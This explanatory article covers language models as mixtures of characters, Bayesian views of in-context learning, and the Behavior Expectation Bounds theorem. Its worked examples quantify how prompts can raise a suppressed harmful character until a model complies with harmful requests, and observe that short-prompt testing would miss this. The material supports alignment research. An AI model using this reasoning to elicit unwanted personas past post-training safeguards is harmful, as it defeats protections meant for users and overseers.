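# Language models as mixtures of characters, and the limits on suppressing the unwanted ones

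## How a language model comes to speak as many characters

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Today's models are mostly neural networks, and developers train them on enormous collections of human writing, including books, news articles, forum threads and code. Many different people wrote that text, so a network that predicts it well can continue a physics lecture as a physicist would and a conspiracy pamphlet as its author would. Researchers describe this as an ability to produce many characters. A character is a consistent way of speaking and acting, and many writers call this a "persona".

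Companies that offer chatbots want the model to speak as one of these characters, a helpful one that refuses dangerous requests, so they train it to make the others unlikely. Whether some prompt can still bring out an unwanted character after this training is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

### Prediction, prompts and the Assistant

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

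p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a sentence, given what came before it, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its sentences. These products shrink quickly. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the products into sums.

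To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible continuations. A prompt is the text present before generation starts, and conditioning on a prompt means keeping only the texts that begin with it and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Conditioning does not change the network's weights (the numbers that training sets). When a prompt changes the model's behavior without changing the weights, researchers call it in-context learning. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, which limits how much text can have this effect. Andreas put it at a few thousand tokens for the models of 2022, and later models accept far more.

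A base model is a model that has learned only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David, who has quietly been seeking the same job. The model finished the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Predicting a plausible ending requires accounting for what Linda and David each want and what they know about each other.

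Even a base model can serve as a crude chatbot when its prompt is a dialogue between a user and a helpful Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. Developers now also adjust the model's weights in a later phase of training called post-training, reinforcing helpful, accurate responses and discouraging harmful ones. The Assistant is the default character that results. Marks and colleagues hold that a post-trained model still works by predicting what a character would say, a view they call the persona selection model.

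### Weighing evidence about who is speaking

Suppose a text comes from one of two characters, one rude and one polite, and a reader has to work out which. Before reading anything, the reader gives each character a probability, the prior. After reading, the reader has a revised probability, the posterior. The revision is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of one character divided by the probability of the other, because Bayes' rule then needs only a multiplication:

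posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the text under the rude character ÷ its probability under the polite one)

A sentence such as "Work it out yourself" might have probability 0.2 under the rude character and 0.02 under the polite one. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The sentence then multiplies the odds of the rude character over the polite one by ten, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-odds. Evidence measured in natural logarithms has the unit nat, so this sentence provides about 2.3 nats of evidence for the rude character.

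If the rude character starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against it, and each new sentence is again ten times as likely under the rude character given everything before it, the odds move like this:

| Sentences read | Odds, rude to polite | Log-odds in nats | Probability of the rude character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 : 100 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 : 10 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 : 1 | 0 | 50% |
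| 4 | 10 : 1 | +2.3 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 : 1 | +4.6 | 99% |

How much a sentence reveals about which character is speaking depends on the text before it. If both characters tend to repeat themselves, either is likely to repeat an insult a fifth time, so the reader learns almost nothing from the fifth copy.

A rude character doesn't say its most telling line every time, of course. The average evidence per sentence, when the rude character really is the one writing, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

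D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over everything P might produce. Say that the rude character uses the telling line with probability 0.2 and otherwise something bland, while the polite one uses it with probability 0.02. Then the divergence is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.98), which is about 0.3 nats. So a reader who simply listens to the rude character needs around 23 sentences to get from odds of 1 to 1,000 to even odds, where three hand-picked sentences would do. Someone who writes a prompt to bring out a character gets to do the picking.

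The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it is infinite if P can produce something to which Q gives probability zero. It is not symmetric. In this example, when the polite character writes instead, the average evidence is about 0.15 nats per sentence in its favor.

A mixture is the distribution that results from picking one component at random, with a fixed probability for each, and letting that component write the whole text. If a language model's output distribution is a mixture of characters, conditioning on a prompt performs the calculation above automatically, and each character's weight in the continuation is its posterior probability.

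### Where the idea of many characters came from

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made two limited claims in reply to critics who held that a system with access only to text could not capture what people mean to achieve by writing. The first is that current models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. The second is that these representations causally affect what the model generates. He said explicitly that this does not make the model as a whole an agent with beliefs. If its training text came from people who contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the network to contain a single set of beliefs.

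Andreas's clearest evidence comes from a toy encyclopedia, which three types of authors write in equal shares. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists things he believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each ten propositions long and with no label for its author, and trained a small recurrent network on them (an LSTM, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots). Of the trained network's own articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state on A-type articles, it generated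 A-type propositions 89% of the time.

That 98% is probably the best accuracy possible. If the two belief sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, then an O-type author lists five A propositions in a row one time in 32, and five B propositions just as often. Such an author can't be distinguished from one who writes only A or only B propositions, so the maximum accuracy is 97.9%. The small network had learned something very close to the ideal Bayesian calculation. But Andreas had built the encyclopedia as a mixture, so the experiment doesn't show whether web text resembles one.

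Andreas cited other researchers' experiments as evidence from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings, and found a single neuron whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable. Fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Li and colleagues (2021) changed a model's internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the instructions it then wrote never included pouring the beaker out.

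The finding most relevant to characters comes from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and colleagues published in 2022, made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20%. Neither prompt contained any facts about the test questions, so the same weights produced three different rates of truthful answers depending on who seemed to be answering. However, the Professor Smith prompt also explicitly described his wish to be truthful, which makes it partly an instruction. Andreas regarded all of these findings as covering only small parts of what a full model of an agent would need.

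A few months earlier, *Simulators* (janus, 2022) had proposed a broader version. janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a model trained to predict text (the "simulator") to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output (the "simulacra") to the things that move according to those laws. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen in an exam, but nobody blames them for a wrong answer. janus argues that it is likewise a mistake to treat the goals or ignorance of a prompted character as the model's own. janus derives from this distinction the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can "simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives", as competently as the model's power allows.

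These claims rest on argument and long hands-on use of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in sessions that sometimes ran to hundreds of pages, but not on controlled experiments. The argument assumes that training has produced a predictor rather than a system with some other aim, and it applies far more to base models than to models after post-training.

*Simulators* is often taken as a companion to the mixture picture, but janus had reservations about describing a model as a distribution of agents from which the prompt selects one. In janus's view, this description misses that most prompts with coherent continuations never occurred in the training text. Language combines known parts into new wholes, and a model that has learned this can produce characters that nobody ever wrote. The selection also continues as the model writes, because each new token becomes part of the prompt for the next. Andreas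 noticed this continuing selection too but was less troubled by it. In his example, a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are", which anyone could have written. If the model then draws "sentient", everything after it has to fit an author who believes rutabagas are sentient. This token-by-token commitment is mathematically compatible with a mixture, since drawing the tokens one at a time from a mixture gives the same distribution of texts as picking the author first. The endless supply of new characters is harder to reconcile with a fixed list of components.

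### Why it matters which character answers

A model that can state a norm correctly can also write as someone who rejects it, because predicting novels well, like writing them, requires both skills.

This bears on an older dispute about how hard it is to specify human values to a machine. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user defines. A user who wants his mother out of a burning building defines this as distance from the building's center, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of a person's morality, which would take a great deal of writing to specify. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replied that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made this problem look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues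 had suggested. It could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, in plain text that anyone can inspect, and it generally did what users meant, not just what they typed. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky objected that its point had always concerned what a superintelligence must be made to want, not what it could predict or understand. The many-characters picture adds another objection. The judgments Barnett relied on are the Assistant's, and the same weights can produce a character who understands the norm and despises it. If janus is right, better prediction makes the model better at voicing both characters. Barnett has a fair answer, that people who use these systems do in practice get the Assistant, whose conduct as well as knowledge fits what they intended. That seems right for ordinary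 use, but it doesn't tell us how firmly the Assistant stays in place when someone chooses a prompt to dislodge it.

An answer depends on two claims. The first is that a trained model's output distribution is a mixture in which an unwanted character is a component with a fixed share before any prompt. The second is that a prompt can always undo suppression that doesn't fully remove a character. The Behavior Expectation Bounds turn this reasoning into theorems about prompt length. In the arithmetic above, a character with odds of one to a billion against it starts with log-odds of -20.7 nats, and nine sentences that add 2.3 nats each raise it to even odds. A character with a probability of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so no prompt can bring it back.

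## In-context learning as Bayesian inference over characters

Most researchers who study in-context learning write about latent "concepts" or "tasks" instead of characters. A latent concept is anything that shapes a whole document without appearing in it as words, such as its format, its subject or the kind of person who wrote it. A character is one kind of concept, so theorems about concepts apply to characters if characters meet the theorems' conditions.

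### The prediction as a weighted average

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, express a model's prediction as an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The left side is the probability that the model gives to a continuation. On the right, p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability of that continuation if the concept generated the prompt, and p(concept | prompt) is the concept's posterior, which is proportional to its prior times the likelihood p(prompt | concept). The sum runs over all concepts, and becomes an integral if they form a continuous range.

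Take a model with two characters, the Assistant and an unwanted one with a prior of 0.001, and a prompt in which each line is five times likelier under the unwanted character. Four lines multiply its odds by 5⁴ = 625, so its posterior is

(0.001 × 625) / (0.001 × 625 + 0.999) = 0.625 / 1.624 ≈ 0.38

A fifth line raises the factor to 3,125 and the posterior to 3.125 / 4.124, or about 0.76. Suppose the unwanted character would comply with a certain harmful request 90% of the time and the Assistant 1% of the time. The model as a whole then complies about 1% of the time with no prompt, 35% after four lines and 68% after five.

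### When examples reveal the concept behind them

A typical prompt for in-context learning doesn't look like ordinary text. Xie and colleagues use the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", after which GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. But a biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and almost never from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The model has to recognize the concept despite these jumps.

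Xie and colleagues proved that this is possible when the training documents come from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and here the concept determines how likely each move is. The training text is a mixture with one such process for each concept. A prompt consists of independent examples from one concept, θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The model can recover θ* if, for every other concept θ,

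Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ is the average evidence, in nats, that the j-th token of an example provides for θ* against θ. The two terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter. When the condition holds, each additional example counts against the rival concepts on balance, and their weights shrink exponentially. With infinitely many examples, the model's top answer is the best possible one. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because each token adds to the left side while the right side stays fixed. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that θ* was among the training concepts.

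To test this, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from an equal mixture of five concepts, and trained LSTMs and transformers on it. Both became more accurate with more and longer examples in the prompt. In-context learning disappeared when the training text came from a single concept or from random transitions with no concept behind them. It also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from the training text.

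The evidence on model size is weaker than it first looks. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers answered 60%, 81% and 85% of the test prompts correctly. The two larger models predicted held-out training text equally well, so Xie and colleagues inferred that size may help in ways beyond better prediction. But the 95% intervals around the two larger models' scores overlap, and the gap disappears with a vocabulary of 150. An LSTM smaller than any of the transformers reached 96%.

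Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. Exact inference in this mixture can also depend on order, since the hidden state carries some information past the delimiter, but so large an effect is a reason not to simply add up the evidence in a prompt. In a variant of GINC with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was higher with no examples ("zero-shot") than with a few, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggested that the unfamiliar format initially hurts accuracy more than the examples help.

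We can't work out how long a prompt must be from a theorem about infinitely many examples. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a version for finitely many examples that covers mixtures of any kind, not just hidden Markov models, and allows for imperfect training. The number of examples required grows at most polynomially in a few quantities, including the logarithm of one over the smallest prior, so a very rare concept can still be learned in context. The proof requires the smallest prior to be above zero.

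The proof also needs text on either side of a line break to be nearly independent once the concept is given. For any two passages s₁ and s₂, where s₁ ends in the line break, and any concept,

c₁ ≤ P(s₁) · P(s₂) / P(s₁ followed by s₂) ≤ 1/c₁

where c₁ = 1 would mean exact independence. (The passages still depend on each other in the mixture as a whole, because each is evidence about the concept.) Wies and colleagues call their assumptions mild and argue that consecutive paragraphs rarely depend strongly on each other. However, their main theorem also requires the correct answer to lead every alternative by at least 4(1 − c₁²) in probability. At c₁ = 0.9 that is a lead of 0.76, and below about 0.87 no task can satisfy it. A list of unrelated quiz questions might come close enough to independence. A conversation, in which a character responds to what came before, probably doesn't.

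The guarantee also requires the examples to be distinctive. Every token must have a probability of at least some positive c₂ under every concept, and the key lemma requires an average of more than 8 · ln(1/(c₁c₂)) nats of evidence per example. The main theorem states this condition without the factor of eight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the lemma requires at least about 87 nats per example and the theorem at least about 11. The lines in the worked example provide 1.6 nats each. So the guarantee covers long, distinctive demonstrations but not prompts made of short, mildly suggestive lines.

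The result holds even when the examples have random labels, because the model can identify the task from the inputs alone. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". In the mixture picture, the model likewise uses the prompt more to identify a character than to learn one.

### Sudden switches in coin-flip sequences

If a prompt shifts weight between a few distinct concepts, behavior should change over a short stretch of text. In the worked example, the unwanted character's weight climbs from 2% after two lines to 94% after six. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) looked for such switches in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They gave a model a repeating series of heads and tails and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. After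 only a few flips, the model assigned a high probability to the random process. Past a certain length, which depended on the pattern, it rapidly switched to assigning an equally high probability to the non-random algorithm. When asked to continue a series instead, models went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern.

They interpret these S-shaped curves as a sign that the model acts on its single most probable hypothesis, rather than averaging over all of them as in the formula above. The curves don't settle this, because averaging over two hypotheses also gives an S-shape. If a pattern predicts each flip with certainty, its odds against a fair coin double with every flip, so its weight in the average rises from 1% to 99% in about 13 flips. The switches do support the idea that the model moves between a small number of distinct hypotheses, at least for coin flips.

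### A test that exact Bayesian prediction must pass

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every exact Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data is irrelevant, as it is for repeated flips of one coin. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips. Its forecast for flip 51 must equal its forecast for flip 60, averaged over everything it might generate for the flips in between. In general, for every k,

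p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

The flips that a model generates for itself contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't move its forecast up or down. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, on data from a biased coin, a bell curve, and an invented medical setting with one symptom and one disease. They had each model continue the data many times and compared its continuations with those of an exact Bayesian predictor. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more frequent when they generated 100 more. On the bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the medical data,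 failed there too.

Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They also granted that a language model "can at best approximate" Bayesian learning, and that small errors accumulate over a long continuation. A model that departs from the Bayesian rule at 1% of its steps has a 22% chance of departing at least once in 25 coin flips and a 63% chance in 100. Accumulated errors might explain why the short and long coin-flip runs differed, but not the failures on the bell curve, where the continuations were only 50 numbers long.

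The order of sentences matters in almost any text a character writes, so a perfect mixture of characters could still violate the property as Falck and colleagues state it. But a similar property holds for every mixture. When the mixture continues its own text, the posterior weight of each component must stay the same on average. A model that tends to shift toward one character as it writes is therefore not an exact mixture of consistent characters.

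Two years later, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test in a setting closer to ordinary use. They had a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question over and over, with its earlier answers still in the prompt, and calculated its exact probability for each option. The average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. When they added to the prompt five answers that the model had given separately, much of the drift disappeared. The result is more favorable than the one from 2024, but Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property and don't prove it. Even a program that ignored the question and repeated its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency would have the full property.

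### Tasks outside the training mixture

A model can update correctly on evidence and still start from a different prior than its training data would suggest. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of this in small transformers. In the experiment, each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example is a random input x, also a list of eight numbers, and a target y = w · x plus noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each target from the examples before it.

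Raventós and colleagues trained each transformer on a fixed set of tasks and varied the size of the set. The best predictor for a fixed set is the weighted average described earlier, which weights each training task by how well it explains the examples so far. But if w can be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits w to the examples while keeping its numbers small.

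The transformers matched the weighted average when they were trained on up to about 64 tasks, and they did badly on new tasks. They moved toward ridge regression as the number of training tasks grew, with the clearest change between 16,384 and 32,768. Further training on the same tasks made a transformer more like the weighted average if the number of tasks was below that threshold, and more like ridge regression if it was above. Transformers above the threshold solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, even though the weighted average would have had a lower error on their training tasks.

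"Non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. Ridge regression is also exact Bayesian prediction, but with a prior that covers every possible task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) builds on this by comparing trained transformers with two Bayesian predictors, one whose prior contains only the training tasks and one whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from.

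If language models behave similarly, a character's share of the training text may be a poor guide to its prior weight in the model. A model trained on enough different writers could also produce characters that none of them voiced, as janus argued from experience with GPT-3. The output could still be a mixture, but over a continuous range of characters, and the prior weight would then belong to a region of similar characters rather than to any single one. The failure of GINC-trained transformers on new concepts isn't evidence against this, because five training concepts is very few by the standard of these experiments. It is unclear how many "tasks" web text contains, and Raventós and colleagues leave open how to count them.

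### In-context learning as gradient descent

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes another explanation of in-context learning, without latent concepts. Developers train networks by gradient descent, calculating how the error depends on each weight and then moving every weight slightly to reduce the error. The paper proposes that a transformer can carry out similar steps within its own calculations, using the examples in the prompt, while its weights stay fixed.

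The regression problem above shows how. Start with a guess of w = 0. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the guess to η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This adds up the earlier targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, computes sums of much the same form. The 2022 paper gives explicit weights that make a simplified "linear" attention layer perform exactly one step, and reports that trained transformers with several such layers match one step per layer.

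The difference between the two explanations could matter a lot for characters. If a prompt works like a short period of training, it might produce behavior that no component had before, and we could no longer use a component's prior weight to predict how long a prompt has to be to elicit that component.

The two explanations are compatible. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss performs one step of gradient descent. It also shows that minimizing the loss moves the layer toward the Bayes-optimal predictor, which in this problem is ridge regression. The layer would then be using gradient descent to approximate Bayesian prediction.

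There is less evidence from real language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that earlier experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples, which language models aren't trained to do. They found that in-context learning and actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B differ in how sensitive they are to the order of examples and in how they change the output distribution. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) answers a similar objection about order by noting that gradient descent does depend on order when it processes examples one at a time, though not when it processes them all at once. This doesn't explain the different effects on the output distribution.

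### The Bayesian account as an approximation of behavior

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that it only approximates what a model does, whatever the calculations inside. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian scaling law and a 2025 belief-dynamics model by Bigelow and other colleagues both use it this way, as a curve to fit to behavior.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) make the same limited claim explicitly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 on coin flips, and all the models started with a bias toward heads. When base models were told how unfair the coin was, they mostly ignored this and still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing the models actual flips worked much better. Their estimates clearly improved after three flips, but didn't fully reach the true odds even after a hundred. Gupta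 and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's probability of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through a series of 100 flips. The models adapted faster than ordinary Bayesian updating would. A version that discounts older evidence by a constant factor at each step fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The discount reduces the weight of the prior as well as that of the old flips. If it applied to characters too, a low prior would offer less protection than the exact calculation suggests. With a discount factor of 0.9 per line applied to the log-odds, the unwanted character in the worked example would have a posterior of 73% after four lines instead of 38%. The discount was measured only on coins, so this example only illustrates how much a small departure from exact updating can matter.

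Networks trained specifically for inference come closer to the exact answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues compared transformers with slow but accurate methods of calculating posteriors. The transformers often matched or approached those methods, including on real datasets. *Universal priors* (2026) covers the case where data come from one of a few known distributions and a predictor has to infer which one, a problem similar to inferring which character is speaking. The gap between the trained transformer and the exact Bayesian estimator was very small compared with the estimator's own error.

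Such experiments show that a transformer can approximate Bayesian inference when it is trained on inference problems with known answers. They provide less evidence about language models, whose components nobody knows in advance. *Universal priors* also found that on inputs longer than those in training, the transformer's behavior fitted a modified form of Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power. If that power were one half, each line of the worked example would provide 0.8 nats of evidence instead of 1.6, and the unwanted character would need nine lines instead of five to become the more likely one.

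## The Behavior Expectation Bounds: definitions, proof and experiment

Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a theorem about learning a task from finitely many examples, which requires neighboring passages to be nearly independent. With Yotam Wolf and later Oshri Avnery, they adapted its method to unwanted behavior in chatbots and dropped the independence condition. They presented the resulting framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). Its main theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to elicit an ill-behaved component from a mixture, however small that component's share was before the prompt.

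### Scores for sentences and for models

The framework assigns each sentence a behavior score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for a given kind of behavior. A sentence can score high on one behavior and low on another. In examples from Wolf and colleagues, "Are you an idiot? You have to see a doctor ASAP." is helpful but rude, and "I kindly suggest that you stop trying to quit smoking." is polite but unhelpful. The theorems assume that every sentence has a correct score, but not that anyone can calculate it.

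A model's expected score is the average score of the sentences it produces, weighted by their probabilities. If P is the model's output distribution and x is a prompt, the expected score after that prompt is

B_P(x) = Σ P(s | x) · B(s)

where B(s) is the score of sentence s, and the sum runs over every sentence that could come next. If a model follows some prompt with a sentence scored +1 in 99% of cases and a sentence scored −1 in the other 1%, its expected score after that prompt is 0.98. In this framework, the purpose of post-training is to raise such averages.

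The score depends only on the next sentence, so a model that opens with a polite refusal and then gives dangerous instructions would score well. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, which would change the numerical values in the theorems but not their form.

An attacker wants to lower the model's expected score to some level γ, where −1 ≤ γ < 0. A model is "γ-prompt-misalignable" if, for every margin ε > 0, some prompt brings its expected score below γ + ε.

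### The two components and how far apart they must be

The case for treating the model as a mixture rests on where its training text came from. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues name GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia as examples of sources, each with its own distribution of text. A model that has learned them all would be a weighted sum of these distributions. Putting the ill-behaved sources into one group and the rest into another leaves two components:

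P(x) = α · P₋(x) + (1 − α) · P₊(x)

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the prior weight of P₋. After a prompt x, its posterior weight is

w(x) = α · P₋(x) / (α · P₋(x) + (1 − α) · P₊(x))

We can write any distribution as a mixture of two others, so assuming that a distribution splits in two is a weak assumption by itself. The model's expected score is the weighted average of the two components' scores, so one component always behaves at least as badly as the whole model. The theorem depends on two further conditions.

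One condition is that P₋ must be reliably bad, meaning that its expected score is γ or lower after every possible prompt. A character who insults people but becomes courteous when asked nicely would not qualify.

The other condition is distinguishability. Suppose the ill-behaved component, P₋, has written n sentences. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P₋ and P₊ for the next sentence, averaged over everything P₋ might have written so far, is greater than β for every n, including n = 0. This means that each new sentence from P₋ must provide, on average, more than β nats of evidence that it came from P₋ rather than P₊, however much text came before it.

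This requirement is weaker than the one in the first version of April 2023, where Wolf and colleagues required the divergence to exceed β after every possible prompt. A rude character and a polite one might well continue a half-written recipe in the same way, and one such prompt would have violated the condition. The 2024 published version allows such prompts as long as the average divergence over text written by the ill-behaved component stays above β.

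### Theorem 1

If a behavior meets these conditions for some α greater than zero, then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of

n = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. (If n is not a whole number, it has to be rounded up.)

The term ln(1/α) is roughly the evidence needed to raise the ill-behaved component from its prior weight to even odds. ln(1/ε) is the further evidence needed to make the well-behaved component's influence negligible, and ln 4 is a constant of about 1.4 nats. Dividing the sum by β converts it from nats to sentences.

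In April 2023, Wolf and colleagues wrote that if a model has any finite probability of negative behavior, there is a prompt for which it "will exhibit negative behavior with probability 1". The theorem is narrower than this summary. It requires a whole component that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable, so an occasional bad sentence is not enough. It also guarantees only that the expected score comes close to γ, which could be well above −1. The abstract of the published version adds that the result holds "within the limits of this framework".

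### The proof in three steps

**Evidence accumulates.** Take a text x of n sentences. The logarithm of P₋(x)/P₊(x) is a sum of n terms, one for the evidence that each sentence adds to the sentences before it. If P₋ writes the text, each term has an average greater than β, by the definition of distinguishability, so the average of the sum is greater than βn. At least one text must reach the average. So there is a prompt x with

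P₋(x) / P₊(x) > e^(βn)

This step doesn't require the sentences to be independent, because each term already takes the earlier sentences into account.

**The mixture's predictions approach those of P₋.** By Bayes' rule, the prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by P₋(x)/P₊(x), which is more than e^β for each sentence. The weight left for the well-behaved component is less than one divided by the new odds:

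1 − w(x) < ((1 − α)/α) · e^(−βn) < (1/α) · e^(−βn)

However small α is, it is a fixed number, while e^(−βn) shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer.

**The expected score follows.** After the prompt, the model's expected score is the weighted average of the two components' scores. The score of P₋ is at most γ. The score of P₊ can exceed that of P₋ by at most 2, since all scores lie between −1 and +1. This gives

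B_P(x) ≤ γ + 2 · (1 − w(x)) < γ + (2/α) · e^(−βn)

With the n from the theorem, e^(−βn) equals αε/4, so the last term is ε/2. The expected score is therefore below γ + ε, as the theorem claims. The proof would also work with ln 2 in place of ln 4. Wolf and colleagues reach an equivalent inequality with a longer proof, in which they first bound how far the mixture's probability for each possible sentence can differ from that of P₋.

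The proof shows only that at least one suitable prompt exists, not that a typical text from the ill-behaved component works equally well. A separate theorem covers typical texts, under an extra condition on how much the evidence varies.

### An ill-behaved component with a weight of one in a billion

Let α be one in a billion, β be 5 and ε be 0.1. Then ln(1/α) is 20.7, ln(1/ε) is 2.3 and ln 4 is 1.4. The sum is 24.4 nats, and dividing by β gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough.

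To see the intermediate steps, suppose each sentence provides exactly 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Suppose also that the ill-behaved component has an expected score of −0.8 and the well-behaved one a perfect +1.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of the ill-behaved component | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | +1.00 |
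| 1 | 1 : 6,700,000 | 0.00001% | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1 : 45,000 | 0.002% | +1.00 |
| 3 | 1 : 306 | 0.3% | +0.99 |
| 4 | 1 : 2.1 | 33% | +0.41 |
| 5 | 72 : 1 | 99% | −0.78 |

The log-odds rise steadily from the first sentence, but the expected score barely moves until the fourth. Someone who tested this model only with prompts of up to three sentences would find almost nothing wrong with it.

The prompt's length depends much less on how rare the ill-behaved component is than on how hard the two components are to tell apart. If post-training made the ill-behaved component another thousand times rarer, the required evidence would grow by 6.9 nats, and the prompt would need 1.4 more sentences. If the two components were ten times harder to tell apart, with β at 0.5, the prompt would need 49 sentences instead of five.

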